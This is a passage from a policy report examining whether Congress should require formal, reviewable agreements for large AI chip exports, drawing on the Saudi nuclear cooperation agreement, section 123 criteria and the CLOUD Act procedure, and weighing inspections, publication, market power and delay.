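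Because no statute required a ban on enrichment and reprocessing, members of Congress could only urge one. In November 2025 the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jim Risch, and its senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, called for a ban in any Saudi agreement. Marco Rubio had gone further as a senator, writing a bill with Markey that would have required both the ban and the Additional Protocol, but as secretary of state he co-signed the memorandum that accompanied an agreement containing neither. By December, Risch was arguing against the resolution. "We want them to do this with us," he told the Senate, and other opponents warned that Riyadh would otherwise turn to China.

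If Congress had made the Additional Protocol a tenth criterion, the president would have had to exempt the Saudi agreement from it, and both chambers would have had to approve the exempted agreement. The Senate might still have approved it, because 50 of the 99 senators who voted on 8 December sided with the administration. But some of those 50 might have been less willing to vote for the agreement than to let it take effect without a vote. If approval had been delayed until January, a Democratic majority in either chamber could have blocked the agreement without facing a veto.

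Congress would therefore need to decide which terms of a chip agreement it considers indispensable and make those the statute's criteria. If inspectors' access to data centers is one of them, neither a resolution calling for it nor a report explaining its absence would secure it.

Congress can still act after the agreement takes effect. The sponsors have promised to return to the subject when Democrats take control, and AGSI expects the new Congress could use legislation, oversight and the budget to make the agreement hard to implement. Congress could also impose conditions on exports, as it did with China in 1985. The president could veto those conditions too, but Congress might attach them to a bill he wants to sign.

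### What readers of the agreement could check

The administration at first sent Congress the whole agreement as a classified document. Lee, Kim and Madhani (2026), in *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress*, called this unusual because earlier agreements had been public, even when they had classified annexes. By 1 September, however, the Arms Control Association had reviewed the agreement, a separate arrangement on inspections, and the unclassified proliferation assessment. Two side letters remain classified.

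#### Enrichment

President Trump had written of the deal, "There will be no enrichment of material!" Anyone could now compare that with the text, which says that uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. A plant that uses American technology could enrich uranium up to 5 percent uranium-235, enough for ordinary reactor fuel, or up to 20 percent after a further study. Weapons designers generally want about 90 percent, but reaching 20 percent takes most of the work needed to get there.

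Supporters could also find some answers in the text. Menton notes that it does not oblige the United States to supply sensitive technology, and that the study may only postpone the question. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there was no near-term reason for enrichment in a country without a reactor. But Menton also considers the concessions unnecessary for such a new nuclear programme, since most agreements require American consent to enrichment without specifying how the customer might get it.

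#### Inspections

Published terms would let readers check whether inspections are allowed and which sites they cover. The inspection arrangement lets the IAEA visit "covered sites", where the two countries work together, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there. Saudi Arabia must describe each building and its use, and update the information every year. The arrangement does not appear to let inspectors visit undeclared sites, and it probably excludes uranium mines that Saudi Arabia runs alone. An Additional Protocol would cover both the undeclared sites and the mines.

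Inspectors who can visit only covered sites can determine whether Saudi Arabia has diverted American material, but they cannot rule out a secret programme elsewhere. Similarly, chip inspectors with access only to approved data centers could establish that chips were missing, but could not search for them in an unlisted warehouse.

Other countries' published agreements helped both sides too. Wright said that only two American nuclear partners had accepted the Additional Protocol. Menton showed that all but two, Argentina and Brazil, had accepted it. But she also found that only two of the 26 agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the full "gold standard" of accepting the protocol and giving up enrichment and reprocessing. Supporters could fairly say that critics were holding Saudi Arabia to a standard that few others meet.

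#### The proliferation assessment

The State Department writes the assessment to accompany an agreement that the administration wants, so it is unlikely to be neutral. In the Saudi assessment, the department concludes that the agreement "contains strong nonproliferation terms". It acknowledges that the crown prince made "concerning public statements" about acquiring a nuclear weapon if Iran does, but points to Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to peaceful use. The assessment does not discuss how the deal fits with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which discourage sales of enrichment technology to countries without an Additional Protocol.

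Officials still had to acknowledge in the assessment that "Saudi Arabia currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations." AI chips are dual-use goods, so this affects whether Riyadh could stop a Saudi company from sending them elsewhere. The US government disclosed it because of a nuclear agreement, not because of the chips it had approved for Humain eight months earlier.

The Commerce Department published a quantity for Humain's chips but no security standard. The public therefore cannot find out whether American inspectors may enter a data center that houses them, although it can find out how much notice inspectors must give before visiting a Saudi enrichment plant, which may never be built.

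#### What stayed secret

The classified side letters may contain some of the most important terms. One reportedly describes how far Saudi Arabia must favour American nuclear suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the joint study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium alone or with another supplier after ten years. The Arms Control Association suspects that this term is also in a side letter. If so, readers of the public text can see that there will be a two-year study, but not what happens if it does not support the plant.

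The agreement's text also omits a political condition. The day after the Saudi minister signed, Trump announced that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. Trump had formally approved the agreement a week earlier, Davenport (2026) notes in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. The administration sent the text to Congress unchanged, with no mention of the accords, yet officials still insist on the condition.

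Negotiators object that publishing chip terms would lead other countries to seek the same concessions. The UAE's nuclear agreement, for example, allows for revision if a neighbour gets more permissive terms from the United States, and the UAE can now read the exact terms Saudi Arabia obtained. But this risk can also give officials a reason not to make a concession they know will spread.

### The CLOUD Act model

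Congress more recently created a system of agreements on access to electronic evidence. US law generally prevents American technology companies from giving the contents of a user's messages directly to a foreign police force. The CLOUD Act of 2018 removes that restriction for governments that have a qualifying agreement with the United States. Britain signed the first agreement in 2019, and it took effect in October 2022.

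Like an AI chip agreement, a CLOUD Act agreement opens the way to something that American companies control. The procedure, in section 2523 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, runs as follows:

1. The two governments negotiate an agreement that meets criteria in the statute. Some concern the foreign country's legal system, such as "robust" protections for privacy and respect for the rule of law. Others concern the agreement itself, which must forbid the foreign government from intentionally targeting Americans and allow the United States to review its compliance periodically.
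2. The attorney general, with the agreement of the secretary of state, certifies to Congress in writing that the criteria are met and explains why.
3. Within seven days of certifying, the attorney general sends the agreement to the judiciary and foreign affairs committees of both chambers.
4. The agreement may enter into force after 180 days unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution of disapproval. A committee that sits on such a resolution for 120 days loses control of it.
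5. The government publishes the certification in the Federal Register.
6. Every five years, the attorney general reviews the certification and decides whether to renew it. A renewal requires a report to Congress on how the agreement has worked, what has changed and what problems have arisen. Without a renewal, the agreement no longer qualifies.

Congress has no more power here than under section 123, because the president can veto the resolution, but the timetable would suit chips better. The 180 days are ordinary calendar days, so recesses don't affect the count. If the Saudi nuclear agreement had followed this timetable, it could not have taken effect before 20 February 2027, seven weeks into the new Congress.

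The renewal rule is a bigger improvement. A nuclear agreement typically runs for 30 years without officials having to justify it again. Under the CLOUD Act, officials must justify each agreement every five years based on its record. For chips, that record would be the number of inspections, missing chips and late reports. Congress does not vote on the renewal, but a chip statute could require a vote for any country whose record included a serious breach.

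The act also treats a revision between renewals as a new agreement, but cuts the review from 180 days to 90. For chips, even 90 days might be too long if the governments had to update performance thresholds every year. The agreement could let them make those updates within published limits and reserve the review for changes to the duties themselves.

The act's criteria are a worse model. Officials can disagree in good faith about whether a country's privacy protections are "robust", and the act bars courts from reviewing the attorney general's certification. A chip criterion that required "adequate" export controls would be equally vague. Outsiders could check compliance much more easily if the criterion required a law against unauthorised re-exports of chips, or a right for US inspectors to enter any covered data center within 24 hours.

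The publication rule also has a gap, because it covers the certification and any renewal or termination but does not expressly cover the agreement. Agreement texts become public under the general law on international agreements. Given the administration's first attempt to classify the entire Saudi nuclear agreement, the drafters of a chip statute would do well to require publication of the agreement's text by a fixed date before the review period starts.

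### What to publish and what to classify

Most of an AI chip agreement could be public without helping smugglers or spies. The division below between public and classified material is original to this report, but it follows the practice for nuclear agreements, which have a public text, an unclassified assessment and a classified annex.

| Subject | Public text or assessment | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|
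| Quantity | The country's ceiling, or the formula for it | Intelligence estimates of its total computing power |
| Sites | A list of approved data centers and their approximate size | Floor plans, guard posts and network layouts |
| Security | The standard that each site must meet | Known weaknesses and the plans for fixing them |
| Inspections | Who may enter, at what notice, and what they may examine | Planned visits and the intelligence behind them |
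| Diversion | What counts as a breach and what follows from it | Suspected front companies and how officials identified them |
| The partner's own laws | Whether it controls re-exports and has the staff to enforce the controls | Assessments of corruption or foreign influence |
| Other bargains | Investment pledges and limits on Chinese suppliers | Normally nothing |

Publishing the list of sites would reveal little, because data centers of this size are hard to hide and their owners usually advertise them. A smuggler would also gain little from knowing that inspectors can arrive at 24 hours' notice, and far more from knowing which site they will visit next week.

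Some commercial information, such as the price Humain pays Nvidia for each chip, is a trade secret but not a national security secret. The existing confidentiality rules for licences can protect it, so it need not be published or classified. The agreement can state a ceiling on chip exports to the country without revealing any company's orders.

Investment pledges are the hardest terms to publish because foreign governments may want to keep them private. Even a short public summary of each pledge would help readers judge how much the security terms influenced the US decision to sign.

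The Saudi side letters suggest one further rule, that an annex may explain how the two governments will carry out a duty but should not create, change or cancel one. If the public text gives inspectors access at 24 hours' notice, the annex could name the airport where they will land, but it could not exempt a military data center from inspection. The administration would also have to list every side letter by title and subject and give the full text to the reviewing committees, so that it could not publish strict terms and then waive many of them in a private letter.

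## Whether the nuclear model is the right one

Four of the nine nuclear criteria have no workable counterpart for chips. This weakens one common argument for copying section 123, which is that chips, like uranium, are a scarce physical input to something dangerous and so need similar rules. Drafters can also reason from how governments behaved after making promises about reactors. A government that would exploit a vague promise about a reactor would probably exploit one about a data center, even if the two have little in common physically.

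*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars who make the comparison usually justify it by similarities such as the scale of the possible harm. Critics reply that software is intangible, that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes fast. Hatz's main finding is that much of the comparison's value doesn't depend on similarity. Nuclear history provides concepts and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The differences can also be instructive. Several scholars concluded that inspectors could not track software as they track plutonium, and proposed controlling chips instead.

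This kind of reasoning has limits because nobody can rerun nuclear history under other rules. The review also deals mainly with treaties, the IAEA and domestic regulators. It does not cover section 123, so lessons about bilateral agreements have to come from writing on nuclear trade.

One such lesson is that Congress wrote the nine criteria in stages. Nephew (2020) recounts in *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* that Congress banned nuclear exports in 1946 and reversed itself in 1954, after the Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs anyway. The original section 123 required three guarantees from the customer: to maintain agreed security safeguards, to avoid military use, and to pass nothing on except as the agreement allowed. All three have plausible counterparts for chips. The list did not yet include four criteria that do not carry over well: permanent safeguards, full-scope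 safeguards, the right of return and the rule on transferred technology. Congress could start with a similarly short list for chips, but it lengthened the nuclear list only in 1978, partly in response to India's nuclear test four years earlier.

The case for an agreement requirement rests on four premises, none of which needs chips to be like uranium:

1. Large clusters abroad carry security risks serious enough to need more than a licence.
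2. The United States has enough market power to insist on terms.
3. Fixed public criteria bind governments better than terms negotiated in private.
4. The added security is worth the delay.

### Whether a licence is enough

BIS listed the dangers of large-scale computing in its November 2026 rule, saying that advanced models could help a hostile government develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage, or spread disinformation.

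Ordinary licences may be enough to manage even a serious danger. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the risks of the Gulf deals were real but the United States could address all of them. American companies and their close partners would run most of the chips, so smuggling was unlikely. Large sites are also easy to check. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that officials need only "send someone to a datacenter and count the server racks".

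But several of the measures that Patel and colleagues recommend depend on the host government. They note that anyone with physical access to a chip can fool tracking software, so they want unannounced inspections. They also want a joint US-Emirati working group to write the rules for checking customers, and the two countries' intelligence agencies to cooperate against spies among the staff. No company can guarantee these measures on Abu Dhabi's behalf, so they are a reason to seek a promise from the government, although that promise need not be an agreement reviewed by Congress.

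A better objection is that large clusters may be the wrong target. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, describes the March 2026 indictment of a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers. Prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Smugglers can split their purchases into many orders, each far below a threshold of 200,000 chips. Requiring an agreement could make the largest sites more secure, but stopping most smuggling would still depend on licensing officers, location checks and prosecutors.

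### Market power

A government that dislikes American terms for a reactor can buy from another country. Saudi Arabia sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, according to the Arms Control Association. Ahn and Price (2025) write in *Nuclear Reactor Exports 101*, a briefing for the think tank Third Way, that the main competitors are state-owned and that their biggest advantage is arguably government-backed finance, often on generous terms. Russia has allegedly offered arms as part of a package. Menton writes that rival suppliers have historically asked for fewer assurances than the United States. The United States eventually dropped its two main demands of Saudi Arabia.

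A country that wants 100,000 advanced AI chips has far fewer choices. Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours tighter controls, told the senators that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei also makes few of them. He cited estimates of production in 2026, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300:

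- American companies: about 6.89 million
- Huawei: 62,000 to 160,000

Even at the higher figure, Huawei's entire output would cover less than a third of the 500,000 chips a year discussed for the UAE, assuming those were of B300 class. The gap is smaller when measured by number of chips, because Chinese chips are weaker. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, against roughly 11 million from American vendors. Chinese companies are short of chips themselves, so few are left to export.

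Critics usually object that this advantage will not last and using it will shorten it. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, written by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell against another chip bill, warns that export controls push foreign companies to design American technology out of their products. It also reports Sacks's view that Chinese chipmakers are expanding quickly and will soon compete abroad. Feith replies that Beijing sought self-sufficiency long before the chip controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without comparable American restrictions.

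Present figures support Feith's side of this argument. Even if Huawei's output rose tenfold, it would be less than a quarter of American output in 2026. But a five-year agreement signed in 2027 would run until 2032, well beyond these forecasts. Washington should therefore expect to get better terms now than at the first renewal.

American market power also depends on what the buyer needs. Chinese companies sell "all-in-one" systems that combine chips, software and open models for a single office or ministry. IFP found that Huawei and the software company iFlytek advertised one such system for nearly 70 foreign countries. A hospital could buy one instead of an American system, but nobody could build Stargate UAE from these systems. A high threshold would therefore limit the requirement to sales in which buyers have the fewest alternatives.

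Some buyers have bargaining power. Patel and colleagues point out that the Gulf offers cheap energy and capital while American data centers are running short of electricity. Most of the chips discussed for the UAE would go to American companies, so a refusal would hurt Microsoft or OpenAI as well as G42. Other governments worry about depending on the United States at all. IFP describes countries such as Brazil and Indonesia as hedging between Washington and Beijing. They might accept inspections of American chips but refuse to promise never to buy Chinese ones.

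### Fixed criteria and the "gold standard"

Nuclear trade offers a rough comparison between terms that Congress wrote into law and terms that officials only sought. American partners have accepted the nine statutory criteria, except for India, for which Congress passed a special law. But only two of the 26 agreements in force meet the "gold standard" that officials sought, which includes giving up enrichment and reprocessing.

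The United States asked later partners for commitments like the UAE's, but the National Academies note that this proved difficult in some negotiations. Menton reports that the Biden administration explored ways around Saudi resistance before the Trump administration gave up the demand. He reports that the United States has also become open to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Each exception makes it harder to ask the next country for the full standard. Because the gold standard was only a policy, no administration needed a vote in Congress to depart from it.

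The comparison is imperfect because the gold standard, a promise never to enrich uranium, limits a country's energy policy for decades, while a country can guard its fuel at modest cost. If Congress had made that promise a tenth criterion, some governments might have refused to sign and bought their reactors from Russia.

Nephew, a former State Department sanctions official, argues for relaxing the demand. He thinks it adds an obstacle to exports and may harm nonproliferation in the long run, though he does not blame it for the decline of the American nuclear industry. He also doubts that the promise is worth these drawbacks, because a government can revoke it. Instead of the binding promise, he proposes to discourage enrichment through wider access for inspectors, better verification technology, and sanctions on any country that pursues enrichment after signing an agreement.

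Nephew also sets out the case for strict terms, whose defenders reply that looser rules in the past did not stop customers from diverting American nuclear assistance to weapons. But his remedy would give inspectors more access than they had under those rules. He objects to one demanding criterion, and his argument is compatible with others that are fixed and public.

For chips, this suggests that Congress should fix the terms that inspectors can check and leave the most intrusive promises to negotiation. The statute should include a right to enter any covered data center. A ban on Huawei equipment, or a requirement for American consent to large training runs, would work more like the gold standard, in that a few governments that badly want chips would accept it and officials would spend years making exceptions for the rest. The statute could also list the acts that would stop further exports,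 as a counterpart to Nephew's sanctions.

Private terms avoid this problem by letting officials ask each country for what it will accept, but outsiders cannot tell whether any minimum exists. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes the newest Gulf arrangement, under which Qatar may receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. The announcement lists the subjects of the security requirements, which are physical access, remote access and customer checks. That is more than the department disclosed about the terms for G42 and Humain a year earlier. But it does not give the requirements themselves, so nobody outside the governments can tell whether Qatar promised more or less than the UAE. American officials therefore have no public minimum to cite when the next government asks for easier terms.

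### The cost of delay

A nuclear cooperation agreement takes an average of 400 days from an initial memorandum to entry into force, according to the National Academies, but can take a decade or more with a new partner. An exporter then needs further approvals. Ahn and Price put the average wait at nine months for permission to share reactor technology and 90 days for a Commerce Department licence, the only one of the two that would apply to chips.

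That is a long time in the life of a chip. Developers have used Nvidia's recent designs for their largest models for a median of 3.9 years after release, on Epoch AI's figures. If negotiations began on the day a new chip came out, the agreement and the licence would take up about a third of that period:

(400 + 90) ÷ (3.9 × 365) ≈ 0.34

A reactor that starts a year late can still run for decades. But if world computing capacity doubles every nine months, a fixed order of chips that arrives 400 days late gives the buyer little more than a third of the share of world capacity it would have had if the chips had arrived on time.

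The present system is not fast either. The table counts the time each Gulf arrangement took from the first relevant public announcement, so any earlier private talks would make that time longer.

| Route | Period | Approximate length | Share of 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nuclear agreement | Initial memorandum to entry into force | 13 months | 28% |
| Saudi Arabia, chips for Humain | May to November 2025 | 6 months | 13% |
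| UAE, chips for G42 | September 2024 to November 2025 | 14 months | 30% |
| Qatar, chip deal | May 2025 to November 2026 | 18 months | 38% |

The UAE and Qatar waited longer than a nuclear agreement takes on average and got no public text. It is unclear when Qatar's wait began, because the May 2025 deal was a broad economic partnership and the two governments may have turned to chips only later. But Saudi Arabia got its first approval within six months, sooner than it would have under an agreement that needed a long review by Congress.

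Countries would also bear most of the delay only once. An agreement in effect can cover every later generation of chips until it expires, though each large export would still need a licence. Governments can negotiate while companies build data centers. IFP notes that a new data center can take years to deploy, so a 13-month negotiation need not hold up the first chips. But lenders may not finance a data center before they know that the chips will be allowed in.

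The number of negotiations is a bigger problem than the length of each one. Every chip agreement would at first be with a new partner, and nuclear talks with new partners have sometimes taken a decade. If the State Department could handle four negotiations at a time and each took 400 days, agreements with 20 countries would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The earliest five-year agreements would expire only about seven months after that.

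Congress could shorten the queue by setting a high threshold and a transition period in which BIS kept issuing licences to countries still negotiating. Only a handful of countries with very large projects, where the security benefit is greatest, would then face the delay. With a threshold of 1,000 chips, the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefit.

### Executive flexibility

The November 2026 rule on remote access is good evidence for leaving chip exports to the executive branch. BIS issued the rule as "interim final," which let the agency skip the usual notice and comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An agreement signed before Chinese companies began renting chips on a large scale might not have covered remote access, and the United States would have needed the partner's consent to add it.

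The same discretion can create gaps in export controls. Feith says the Biden administration had included the limits on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in its Diffusion Rule. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 without a formal replacement, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips. BIS took a year to confirm that the limits still applied. The administration also reversed itself on Nvidia's H20, blocking sales to China in April 2025 and allowing them that July.

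Congress can combine agreements with quick rules. Nuclear trade has both agreements and licences, and a chip agreement could likewise set minimum terms that BIS could tighten at short notice. The statute would prevent only the sudden loosening of terms.

### Approving operators instead of countries

BIS could instead approve companies it trusts to build almost anywhere. One approval can cover sites in many countries, and a cloud company can check its customers and cut off their access, which a foreign ministry cannot do. The approach would also cover much of the market. IFP reports that in 2025 American companies directly operated more than a quarter of the AI data centers built outside the United States and made over half of the investment in them.

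The government already relies on this approach. Two thirds of Qatar's chips are for data centers run by American companies, as are four fifths of those discussed for the UAE. BIS also exempts companies headquartered in the United States from its new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, subject to reporting.

However, an American headquarters is a poor test of whether a company can be trusted, as the Super Micro indictment suggests. A proper approval would examine the company's security and record, but even a reliable operator cannot overrule the host government.

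These limits matter less if the chips belong to an American company than if they belong to a state-backed local one. Congress could require an agreement only for large clusters under local ownership, and approve American operators separately. In Qatar's case, the requirement would apply to the 100,000 chips for QAI, the national AI company, while the other 200,000 would depend on the operators' approvals. This would reduce the number of agreements, but the host government would make no promises about the largest sites run by American companies.

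### Promoting exports

The remaining alternative is to attract countries to American technology without asking their governments for much. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program for this purpose in July 2025. (The Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program.) Each export package must cover several layers of an AI system, such as hardware, data, models, security and applications. Supporters such as the America First Policy Institute, in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, expect the program to bring economic benefits at home and an advantage over China.

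*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that the program received three times as many applications as officials expected. In November the department chose its first 33 groups of companies, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The chosen packages get help from diplomats, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal.

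The nuclear market gives this approach some support. If Russia and China won customers mainly through generous finance, as Ahn and Price suggest, better financing might increase American influence more than stricter or looser terms would. But the American government has less money to offer than the companies it wants to steer. IFP puts the combined lending authority of the two main agencies at about $305 billion over six years, for projects of every kind, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

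The program might therefore have little effect on what companies do. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Government backing also cannot create demand. Microsoft and G42 announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Kenya in May 2024 with strong support from both governments, but IFP notes that construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because too few customers wanted the capacity.

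Officials told IANS that the Commerce and State Departments also had too few people for their growing commercial work, and most negotiators of chip agreements would come from those departments. Export promotion could still make agreements easier to obtain. If the Commerce Department reserved faster reviews and financing referrals for countries that had accepted the security terms, governments would have a reason to sign early, even if their planned data centers were still below the threshold.
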